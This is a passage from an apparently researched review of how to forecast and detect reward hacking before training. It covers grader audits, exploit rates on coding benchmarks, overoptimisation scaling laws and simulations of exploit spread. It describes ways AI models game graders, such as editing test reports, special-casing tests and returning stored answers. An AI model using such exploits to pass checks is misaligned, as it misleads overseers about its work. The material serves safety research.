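The same uncertainty arises with language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method that infers a range of plausible reward functions from a language model's behaviour. If the range is wide, the behaviour fits many different objectives and is weak evidence about which one the model would follow in a new setting.

Designers can also ask a language model to write a reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this on pandemic rules, insulin doses and traffic control, with two true objectives for each. They scored the rewards with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which is 1 when a reward ranks runs perfectly.

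A better description of the objective didn't reliably help. For the insulin objective that put health risks first, the model's rewards averaged 0.16 with no description of the objective and only 0.21 with a detailed one that another model had written after reading the true reward's code.

Their alternative method, EARS, uses language models to propose a short list of features and guess the range of each. It then generates summaries of possible runs, such as a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases and a looser one with more. Each question is which of two summaries is better, and EARS chooses pairs that the rewards consistent with all previous answers still rank differently. He and Dragan used the same principle to choose environments, but EARS doesn't need a simulator.

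When a language model answered the questions using the detailed description, EARS averaged 0.84 on the insulin objective. It made little difference on the two traffic objectives, where both methods scored close to 1 when the aim was simply to maximise average speed and about 0.2 when safe distances mattered too. These are averages of three runs, some with wide margins of error.

No people answered questions in these experiments, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people could judge summaries of runs that may be physically impossible. The scores also come from runs saved while training a policy on the true reward, so they measure whether the inferred reward ranks those runs correctly, but not how it ranks the strange behaviour that a policy trained on it might produce.

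## Can an automated search find the exploit first?

A designer who can't think of the exploit can have a program search for behaviour that scores highly on the proxy reward, then examine the results before training the real system. If the search finds the robot tipping over the toy bin, she only has to recognise that this isn't tidying. The quality of the forecast depends on whether the search finds the same exploits that training would.

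### Two early methods

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed a search for cases where the reward is itself a neural network that learns from a person's labels. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

1. An agent takes random actions, and a program learns from the recordings to predict what each action leads to.
2. The program uses these predictions to make up runs that never happened. Some get the highest reward it can find from the current network, and some get the lowest. Others are runs that several copies of the network label differently, or that look unlike any run in the training data.
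3. A person labels each step of these runs as good, neutral or unsafe, and the network learns from the new labels.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied. Only then does an agent act on the reward.

The highest-scoring runs are meant to expose reward hacking. If the network wrongly gives high reward to some behaviour, a search for high reward should find it, and the person's label will correct the mistake.

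In one test, an agent had to reach a goal near its starting corner, on a map with a trap near the opposite corner. The researchers then moved its starting point to the trap's corner. Networks trained only on real runs had not learned that the trap was unsafe, and the agents that relied on them failed 75% of the time. ReQueST had generated artificial runs that went into the trap, so its network labelled the whole trap unsafe and its agent never entered it.

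The test favored the method. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to require placing the imaginary agent anywhere on the map, which the program could do. The labels came from a simulated user who knew the true reward. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when the imagined runs stayed realistic. Reddy and colleagues note that people may find less realistic runs hard to judge.

Some failures are so rare that ordinary testing misses them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to keep a simulated human figure standing, and the figure fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Someone who tested the agent 300,000 times, about as many attempts as it had trained for, would still have roughly a 7% chance of never seeing a fall.

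The agent had fallen much more often earlier in its training. Uesato and colleagues used the records from that period to train a second network to predict how likely a fall is from a given starting pose. They then drew many poses at random, tested the finished agent on the one the network rated riskiest, and repeated this until the agent fell. In the median case, this took 3,100 times fewer attempts than random testing. For an agent driving a simulated car, it took 198 times fewer.

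Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to its weaker versions' failures. It also needs a definition of failure, such as falling over or hitting a wall. It could find the rooms in which the household robot is most likely to break something, but it wouldn't flag bin-tipping unless someone had already defined that as a failure.

### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

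The search that takes the least compute for a language model requires no training. In this method, called *best-of-n sampling*, the designer samples many answers to each prompt from the current model, scores them with the reward she plans to use, and reads the highest-scoring ones. If those answers are full of repetition or flattery, training will probably encourage the same.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours the same behaviour as training does, but only among answers the model already gives. Training repeats this selection many times, and each round starts from a model that has already shifted towards what scored well before, so it can reach behaviour that the starting model would almost never produce.

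The preview can also miss exploits that the starting model produces only rarely. Lyu and colleagues checked 174,760 answers that a small model gave to maths problems. Only 19 matched any of 14 known kinds of empty answer that can fool an AI grader. At that rate, a sample of 100 answers has about a 1% chance of containing one, and the designer would need about 27,600 answers for a 95% chance. She can sort the answers by score to avoid reading them all, but the sample still has to be large enough to contain the exploit.

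The choice of prompts also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%. Models that almost never took a shortcut on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. A preview with easy prompts could therefore reveal few or no exploits even when the reward is badly flawed, so the designer should include problems that the model can rarely solve without a shortcut.

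On the other hand, sampling can catch problems that a more targeted test misses. *Reward models* are networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes four that passed a test for bias towards a certain keyword, because they gave lower average scores to answers that contained it. But when the answers were sampled from a policy whose keyword answers were also of higher quality, all four models gave those answers higher average scores. Picking the highest-scoring answers would have made the keyword more common, even though none of the models favoured the keyword itself.

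### Biases in reward models

A designer can test a reward model for a bias by comparing its scores for answers that differ in one respect, such as length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persisted despite earlier efforts to fix them. It also found two new biases, involving the order of the answers and the writing styles of particular AI models.

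Tests like these usually start from a bias that somebody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for biases too. It took 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored, generated possible explanations for the scores, and discarded those that failed counterfactual checks. Six possible biases remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration, for polished or prestigious-sounding language, and for uncertainty expressed in numbers.

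The researchers then retrained three reward models to ignore such cues, and all three improved on two separate tests of bias. This suggests that the method had found real biases. The result is weaker evidence about what a policy would learn, because a policy can exploit a preference for prestigious language only if it sometimes produces such language.

Some biases may be visible before the reward model exists. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, on identical preference data. The reward models differed in the values they favoured, and the researchers traced the differences to the probabilities the original language models gave to different words. A designer could look for the same patterns in her base model before collecting any preferences.

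*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to a rehearsal of training. It trains a policy, the Hacker, whose only job is to exploit the reward model. The Hacker starts as a copy of the language model that the real training would start from, and it tries to maximise

reward model's score + λ log A − β × (distance from the starting model)

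A is the probability that the answer is genuinely good, as estimated by a second network called the Auditor. If A is 0.9, log A is about −0.1 and the Hacker's penalty is small, but if A is 0.1, log A is about −2.3 and the penalty is much larger. This pushes the Hacker toward answers that score well and that the Auditor also rates as likely to be good. The last term keeps the answers from becoming gibberish, and λ and β set the weights of the two penalties.

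Because the Hacker starts from the right model and learns by trial and error, it can build up an exploit over many steps, which best-of-n sampling can't do. But the real policy has no Auditor to evade, so it may learn an obvious exploit that the Hacker has learned to avoid.

### Agents that audit graders

When an AI system writes code or operates a computer, its reward often comes from a program that runs tests on the result. Language-model agents can read such a program, look for flaws and try to exploit them. Most published audits cover *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems, but training environments use the same kind of grader.

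Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an auditing agent called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular benchmarks. BenchJack first maps where the grader handles anything the tested system could have altered. It then checks the code for eight common types of flaw, such as leaving the answers within reach or relying on a test report that the system can edit. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, using only the information and actions available to a tested model. The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

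Other audits work task by task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses one agent to attack a grader and another to repair it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit and develops the repair method further. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) covers attacks on fewer tasks but checks the results more strictly.

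| Audit | What it searched | What it found | How it confirmed an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 benchmarks | 219 flaws, and a working exploit for every benchmark | Ran the exploit through the official grading |
| *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* | 1,968 command-line tasks | 16% of tasks exploitable | AI judge, plus a manual check of 49 environments |
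| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 command-line tasks | 409 tasks exploitable (22%) | AI judge with human auditing |
| Rajan | 49 bug-fixing tasks | 22% or 58% exploitable, depending on the attacker | Ran the exploit and the correct fix and compared their behaviour |

These counts measure different things. Some of the 219 flaws can't be exploited on their own, according to Wang and colleagues, so the ten working exploits are the more reliable result. An AI judge can also mistake a legitimate solution for an exploit.

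Rajan's audit gives the clearest picture of false alarms. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For each task, a language model has to change the code so that it passes the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of those 14, every passing change correctly fixed the bug, so about one in five of the tasks that looked exploitable was a false alarm.

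Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker, had this problem more often when Rajan didn't show it part of the correct fix. In that case, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct fix. When a bug is small, the shortest change that passes the tests may be the correct fix. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes.

A change that behaves differently from the official fix could still be a reasonable alternative. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, Sonnet 4's rate falls from 22.4% to 8.2%, and Sonnet 5.5's from 57.8% to 21.8%. The true share of exploitable tasks probably lies between each attacker's two figures, unless the attacker missed some.

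Rajan found that repairs need checking too. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. In one set of repairs, an AI judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as now safe, but running the tests confirmed this for only one. A designer who relied on the judge would have started training with six exploits she wrongly thought were blocked.

### Does training find the same exploits?

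An audit shows what a grader will accept, but not what the policy is likely to try. Lyu and colleagues measured both before training and compared their predictions with what happened.

Their policy was a small language model that answered maths problems, and its only reward came from an AI judge that compared its answers with the correct ones. For each of the 14 kinds of empty answer, they measured how often the judge accepted it on 471 problems. They then sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy for each level of difficulty, to see how often it produced each kind. Since each training step used 256 answers, they calculated

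exposure = 256 × (how often the policy produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

An exploit's exposure is the number of times per step that training would initially reward it. Suppose the policy produces 256 answers per step, 2% of them are one kind of empty answer, and the judge accepts that kind 60% of the time. Its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. If the judge accepts another kind 90% of the time but the policy produces it only 0.5% of the time, its exposure is about 1.2. The second kind would look more dangerous in an audit of the judge alone, but the first will probably spread sooner.

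In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the policy learned to exploit its judge. In all 12, the exploit with the highest exposure appeared first. Ranking exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted the first exploit in six of these runs, and ranking them by the policy's habits alone would have done so in two. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit ranked highest on neither measure.

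In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues tested what happens after a repair by blocking one kind of empty answer with a rule and predicting which kind would replace it. Their predictions were right in three runs, whereas predictions from the acceptance rate alone were wrong in all four. The household robot's designer could have used a forecast like this before she bolted down the bin.

This is good evidence that a designer can sometimes predict the exact exploit, but the experiment made prediction easier. The starting policy rarely gave empty answers, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to give them more often. Without this fine-tuning, the policy didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. They also chose among 14 known exploits, so the experiment doesn't show whether an audit would have discovered the right one from scratch.

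Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a different one later took over, usually because the judge accepted it more often. Once nearly all of the policy's answers are exploits of one kind, only something that the judge accepts even more readily can improve its score. A designer who wants to know where a long training run will end up should therefore pay more attention to acceptance rates than one who wants to know where it will start. (Exposure also helps to predict the timing of the first exploit.)

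All 12 exploited runs used hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only answer with any reward, so it gets a larger boost than it would on an easy problem, where most honest answers get the same reward. This is another reason to audit a reward on problems that the system rarely solves.

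No published study seems to have used an agent to audit a coding environment, trained a model there, and compared the exploits that each found. The nearest evidence comes from Rajan, who examined attempts that other researchers had used to train a coding model because they had passed their tests. Of the 873 attempts that Rajan could check, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong, and other AI reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked these verdicts.

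Some of the wrong fixes closely resembled an auditor's exploits. One made an exception for the exact case in the test, and another recognised the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. Others look more like unfinished work. In a second collection, Rajan confirmed nine wrong fixes among 384 successful attempts, and seven of them were incomplete or broke something else. Sometimes the easiest way to get undeserved reward is to do only part of the work, and an auditor told to cheat may overlook this kind of failure.

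An auditor's success rate is also a poor guide to how often other models will cheat. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks broke 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. But among 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Unlike the attacker, those models were trying to solve the tasks. If training keeps rewarding wrong solutions, it could make a model behave more like the attacker.

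### When the system is more capable than its auditor

A designer often has to audit a reward with today's models and then use that reward to train a better model. Rajan's results suggest that the better model will find more exploits. With the same instructions, the share of tasks found to be exploitable rose from 22.4% with Sonnet 4 to 57.8% with Sonnet 5.5. An audit that finds no exploits is therefore evidence only about what models of similar strength would find.

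The auditor can read the grader's code, which the system in training usually can't. Rajan's attackers also saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32%. But a policy in training gets more attempts. In each run by Lyu and colleagues, the policy gave 76,800 answers and received a score for every one.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can protect a grader against stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker model, attacked the graders of 102 command-line tasks with their code in front of it. After each successful attack it repaired the hole, checked that honest solutions still passed, and attacked again. Three stronger models then tried to cheat. The results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful of the three, were as follows:

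| Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt | Original graders | After moving the grader | After repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating with no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with a guide to published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The weaker model clearly helped and did little harm to honest work. But the stronger model still cheated successfully in most attempts when it could read the code, and a system that trains for long enough might learn much of the same information without reading it. Zeng and colleagues also used only tasks that Luna could solve, so the results may not carry over to tasks too hard for the auditor, where it couldn't easily tell an honest solution from a clever exploit.

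Repeating the search helped because each repair changes which exploits are available. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 attacks in advance and made a single repair, Opus 5 still succeeded in at least 72.5% of attempts with the code. In a larger study, Wang and colleagues found that one round of patches stopped almost all of BenchJack's original exploits. But running BenchJack again turned up so many new ones that the rate of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the patched benchmarks. After three rounds on four of the better-designed benchmarks, the rate was below 10%.

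The middle column of the table shows the effect of a different protection, isolating the grader. Before Luna made any repairs, an automatic step moved each grader to a separate workspace that received only the files the task was supposed to produce. This cut Opus 5's success with published exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%, although the program that moved the graders had no list of those exploits. Isolating the grader is like removing an arrow from a causal influence diagram. The system can still submit a bad file that the grader accepts, which helps explain why reading the code remained so useful.

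A search can also work from a fixed list of ways to damage correct outputs, so it doesn't depend on an attacker's ability. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in standard ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted the 780 damaged versions to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs they should have rejected, and Rajan's single-attempt attacks with a language model had broken none of the five. This kind of search gives the same result however capable the system in training is, but it tests only the kinds of damage on its list.

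## Can one forecast how much training a proxy reward will withstand?

Even after a careful audit, a designer will probably have to train on a reward that still has flaws. A proxy usually tracks the intended objective for a while, so early training often helps even when later training does harm. If the designer could predict roughly when the harm begins, she could stop training before then.

Earlier studies predicted how the average quality of a system's behaviour changes as optimisation pressure rises. Several studies from 2026 instead try to predict the training step at which a particular exploit takes over.

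### A curve that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers changed as they optimised it against a learned reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them, and its "gold" score counted as the truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, and optimised the language model against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern they call *overoptimisation*.

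They measured optimisation pressure by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. To compute it, one divides an answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the result over the new policy's answers. KL is measured in nats and is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the new policy always gave the same answer, and the starting policy gave that answer once in 100 tries, the KL would be log 100, or 4.6 nats.

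For best-of-n sampling, KL depends only on n, the number of answers sampled:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives about 6 nats, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of KL and found that two short formulas described the gain in gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down.

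The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
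| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

True quality declines gradually in this example. The designer would have to choose from about 200 billion answers before it fell back to its starting level.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. In the invented example, this would mean predicting the whole decline from data that stop just short of the peak. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a designer could estimate the peak for a large reward model from a few small ones. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, although they compared only these two sizes.

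The peak is harder to predict for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n because it falls at d = exp(α/β − 1), so small errors in the coefficients can move it a lot. If α/β is 3, the peak is at a KL of about 55 nats, but if it is 3.3, the peak is at about 100. The same 10% error would move the best-of-n peak by only 21%. A designer also can't assume that a KL that is safe for one method is safe for the other, because reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same quality.

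Many designers subtract a KL penalty from the reward during training. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They expected a larger benefit from collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model partway through. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same training into k such rounds would add βd log k to the gain, though they didn't test this.

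The reinforcement learning formula also seems to work for methods that train a policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

### What more preference data buys

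Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave better results but couldn't describe the relationship neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula. They treat each possible answer as having a random true quality, and prove that no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the starting policy. σ is how much the answers vary in quality, K is the KL the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy could still use more optimisation. If the data term is smaller, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with.

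Collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make a proxy reward withstand more training. If p = 1, for simplicity, the data term is 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats with 300,000. This 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling on quality by only 37%, and each doubling allows about 0.7 nats more training.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The best true score each proxy allowed grew almost exactly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted nearly as well (0.990 against 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), but a straight line in M fitted poorly (0.571). The trend persisted when noise made about a third of the labels wrong.

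These experiments measured how high the peak was, while the advice about how much KL to allow comes from the theory. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences and real policy training for future work.

### Sudden falls

A designer can extrapolate a smooth curve from its first part, but Pan and colleagues found proxy rewards for which this would have failed. They trained policies of many sizes on their nine proxies, with the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Four of the five proxies that harmed the true reward did so abruptly. Policies below a certain size behaved acceptably, but larger ones behaved differently and the true reward dropped sharply. They call these changes *phase transitions*.

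In the motorway ramp example, small networks let cars on the ramp merge, which slowed traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped them from merging at all. Someone who had watched only the small networks would have seen merging work fairly well, with no milder form of the blocking to extrapolate from. In the pandemic simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions well before hospitals filled up. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but people might not have tolerated rules with so little visible reason.

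The exception was a diabetes treatment proxy that counted a patient's health risk but not the cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but raised the cost, without a sudden change in behaviour.

Whether a proxy looked safe could also depend on how the researchers increased optimisation pressure. In the arcade game Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. It appeared harmless when the researchers enlarged the network, but when they trained for longer in a separate test, the true reward rose and then fell. A designer who checks her reward only on bigger models could miss this decline.

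The difference between smooth and sudden failures may come partly from what the researchers measured. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which could hide an exploit that took over completely on a few kinds of prompt. A reward model also makes many small mistakes that a policy can exploit gradually, whereas a traffic policy follows one strategy, which either lets the cars merge or doesn't. Gao and colleagues caution against extrapolating their curves to models that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs could not.

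Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends isn't enough and suggest comparing each new policy with a smaller one that people have checked. They tried three simple ways of flagging a policy whose actions differ too much from those of the checked policy. Each did only slightly better than guessing, or worse than guessing, on at least one of five tasks.

### Stopping early and staying close

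A designer who can't predict the peak may still be able to stop before it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, and limits how much performance the rule can sacrifice. The paper represents each policy as a point inside a many-sided shape, positioned by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Training moves the point in the direction that increases the proxy, which at first tends to improve the true reward too. When the point reaches a face of the shape, it can only move along that face, which may improve the proxy while worsening the true reward. Stopping early avoids this but gives up further improvement if the proxy would have stayed reliable.

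Another option is to keep training but limit the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, in the hope that a policy that stays close won't fail badly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether this works depends on how common very large reward errors are. Enormous errors are too rare to matter when the errors are *light-tailed*, like the heights of adults. If they are *heavy-tailed*, like losses from earthquakes, a few enormous errors can dominate the average, and a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model.

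Suppose, for example, that the grader overrates a particular answer by a million points, and the starting model gives that answer once in a trillion times. A new policy gives it once in a million times and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Its average reward is about one point higher, but its KL from the starting model is only about 0.00001 nats, so a KL penalty would barely increase. If even rarer answers had even larger errors, the policy could gain the same point with even less KL.

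Kwa and colleagues searched for such errors in existing reward models, and the errors they found looked light-tailed. They also proved that, with light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty can make a policy as useful as one likes. This seems to clash with the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. The likely explanation is that the fall comes from something other than random error. If the errors were independent noise with a normal distribution, as Gao and colleagues show, a fixed share of any gain in proxy score would be real:

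real share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

That share might be small, but it is never negative, so true quality would never fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the reward model had seen in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length after it has stopped helping. A light tail is therefore reassuring about only one danger.

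A grader that awards only 0 or 1 can't make enormous errors, so heavy-tailed errors aren't a problem for it. A single exploit can still come to dominate the model's outputs during training, and most of the 2026 forecasts concern graders of roughly this kind.

### Planted words

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that hosts AI training, describes a cheap way to watch an exploit spread. The company's researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on short writing tasks and added a hidden reward for using a particular word:

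reward = (1 − w) × task score + w × (1 if the word appears, otherwise 0)

The prompt never mentions the word, so any rise in its use comes from training. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the researchers planted a different word each time.

| Planted word | Share of answers containing it before training | Steps until half of answers contained it |
|---|---|---|
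| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling of that frequency saved roughly three to five steps. Prime Intellect reports that the relationship flattens below 1%. Ocean and copper fit that pattern, but Tuesday was half as common as copper and took more than twice as long. The lowest frequencies may also be too imprecise to fit any curve. All six percentages match whole numbers of occurrences in 640 answers, so the lowest three could be based on only one, two and three occurrences.

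Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits take longer to learn but are not safe to ignore. This is a sensible warning against dismissing a behaviour seen once in several hundred answers. But the company's claim that no exploit is too rare to be learned goes too far for a run of fixed length. Each of these runs produced 12,800 answers, so an exploit with a frequency of one in a million would have had only about a 1% chance of appearing at all, unless training on something else had made it more common first.

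The difficulty of the honest task also mattered. In another set of runs, the planted word was always "silver", and the model had to follow rules such as avoiding commas and writing exactly five sentences. The researchers varied only how many rules counted and how those rules combined into a score.

| How the task score worked | What happened to it | Steps until half of answers contained "silver" |
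|---|---|---|
| Every rule had to be met | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one rule was enough | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Training compares answers within a group, so when they all get the same task score, whether 0 or 1, the planted word determines which ones it reinforces. When the model can still improve at the task, differences in task score also affect which answers it reinforces, so the word has less influence. Each version has only one figure, so a gap as small as the one between 47 and 51 steps may be chance.

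This can make a repair backfire. The researchers added a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver". The rule was so hard to follow that the task score stopped improving, and the model used "silver" more. This is another reason to check that a repair doesn't shut out honest attempts.

Prime Intellect also looked for a sign that an exploit was about to take over. Differences in the hidden reward among answers to the same prompt peaked within two steps of takeover. This is expected mathematically, because the variance of an event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The peak confirms that an exploit has arrived but gives almost no advance warning.

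### Estimating exploits too rare to count

To directly measure how often a one-in-a-million exploit appears, a designer would have to generate millions of answers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such frequencies by *importance sampling*, which means sampling from a source that produces the rare event more often, then giving each occurrence less weight to compensate.

The researchers assumed that a model usually reasons its way to an exploit before carrying it out. They therefore made a helper by training a copy of the model on examples of exploits, and used the first few words of the helper's reasoning to start the original model off. The estimate is the average, over many attempts, of

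(1 if the attempt is an exploit, otherwise 0) × p/q

where p is the probability that the original model would have written that opening by itself, and q is the probability that the helper would. If the helper writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts and the original model would write it once in a million, each exploit that follows counts as only 1/10,000 of an exploit.

EleutherAI tested this on coding problems with deliberately flawed graders, each with its own kind of exploit. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model on some kinds of exploit and tested it on others at several points in training. They then compared the estimated exploit rates with the rates they measured by brute force.

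| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first estimate is nearly 100,000 times too low. A designer who relied on the early estimates would have thought an exploit practically impossible when it was happening about three times in 10,000. The estimates improve only once exploits are common enough to count directly, which makes the estimates unnecessary. Even then, they can exceed 100% because a few heavily weighted attempts can dominate the average.

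The main reason seems to be that most early exploits weren't deliberate. Of the 56 exploits observed at checkpoint 15, 62.5% came with no mention of cheating, bypassing or the like in the model's reasoning. The model was attempting the problem normally and happened to write code that the grader wrongly accepted. The helper's openings steered the model towards deliberate cheating, so they didn't reproduce the way most early exploits arose.

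The trend in the estimates was much more useful than their size. EleutherAI used it to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed a 10% rate. They scored the predictions by how often an exploit that later exceeded 10% had a steeper trend than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.90 using the first two checkpoints and a perfect 1 using the first three. Openings written by Claude, an unrelated model, scored 0.27 and 0.52.

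EleutherAI doubts that this test was hard enough. The exploit spread in six of the 16 cases, all in the model trained to exploit graders. Of the ten cases where it didn't spread, two came from that model and eight from models trained on other material, so the method could have scored well largely by telling the models apart. The researchers also taught the model from examples instead of using reinforcement learning, partly because this gave a more predictable learning curve. A forecaster would need to tell which exploits will spread within a single reinforcement learning run, and this experiment barely tests that.

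### Simulating a training run

SimHack, the program by Deng and colleagues, predicts the onset of hacking (the step at which hacks reach half of the sampled attempts) before a run starts. For each training problem, it keeps only the probabilities that the model solves the problem correctly, hacks the grader, or does something else. It uses these three probabilities as its *state* instead of modeling the network's billions of parameters.

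Each simulated training step has two parts. SimHack first draws imaginary attempts at the scheduled problems, using the current probabilities. If a problem has a 5% chance of a hack and the model gets 16 attempts, some draws will contain no hacks and others will contain one or two. It then updates the state according to what it drew:

new state ∝ α × old state + β

The multiplier α strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the attempts just drawn, and a hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others. The program actually applies the rule to changes in log-odds, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. SimHack learns how to calculate α and β from records of a few real training runs, called reference runs.

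The update gives more influence to attempts that beat the others at the same problem, as the real training does. In these experiments, code that runs earns 0.5 points, and passing the grader, honestly or not, earns 3 more. If one of 16 attempts passes by hacking and the other 15 run but fail, the hack scores 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If half of the attempts pass, each passing attempt scores only 1 standard deviation above the average. The update therefore strongly reinforces a rare hack on a hard problem, which fits what Lyu and colleagues found about hard maths problems.

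Because the draws are random, repeating the simulation gives a range of onsets. Real training varies in the same way, since the model may happen to make different attempts in two runs with identical settings.

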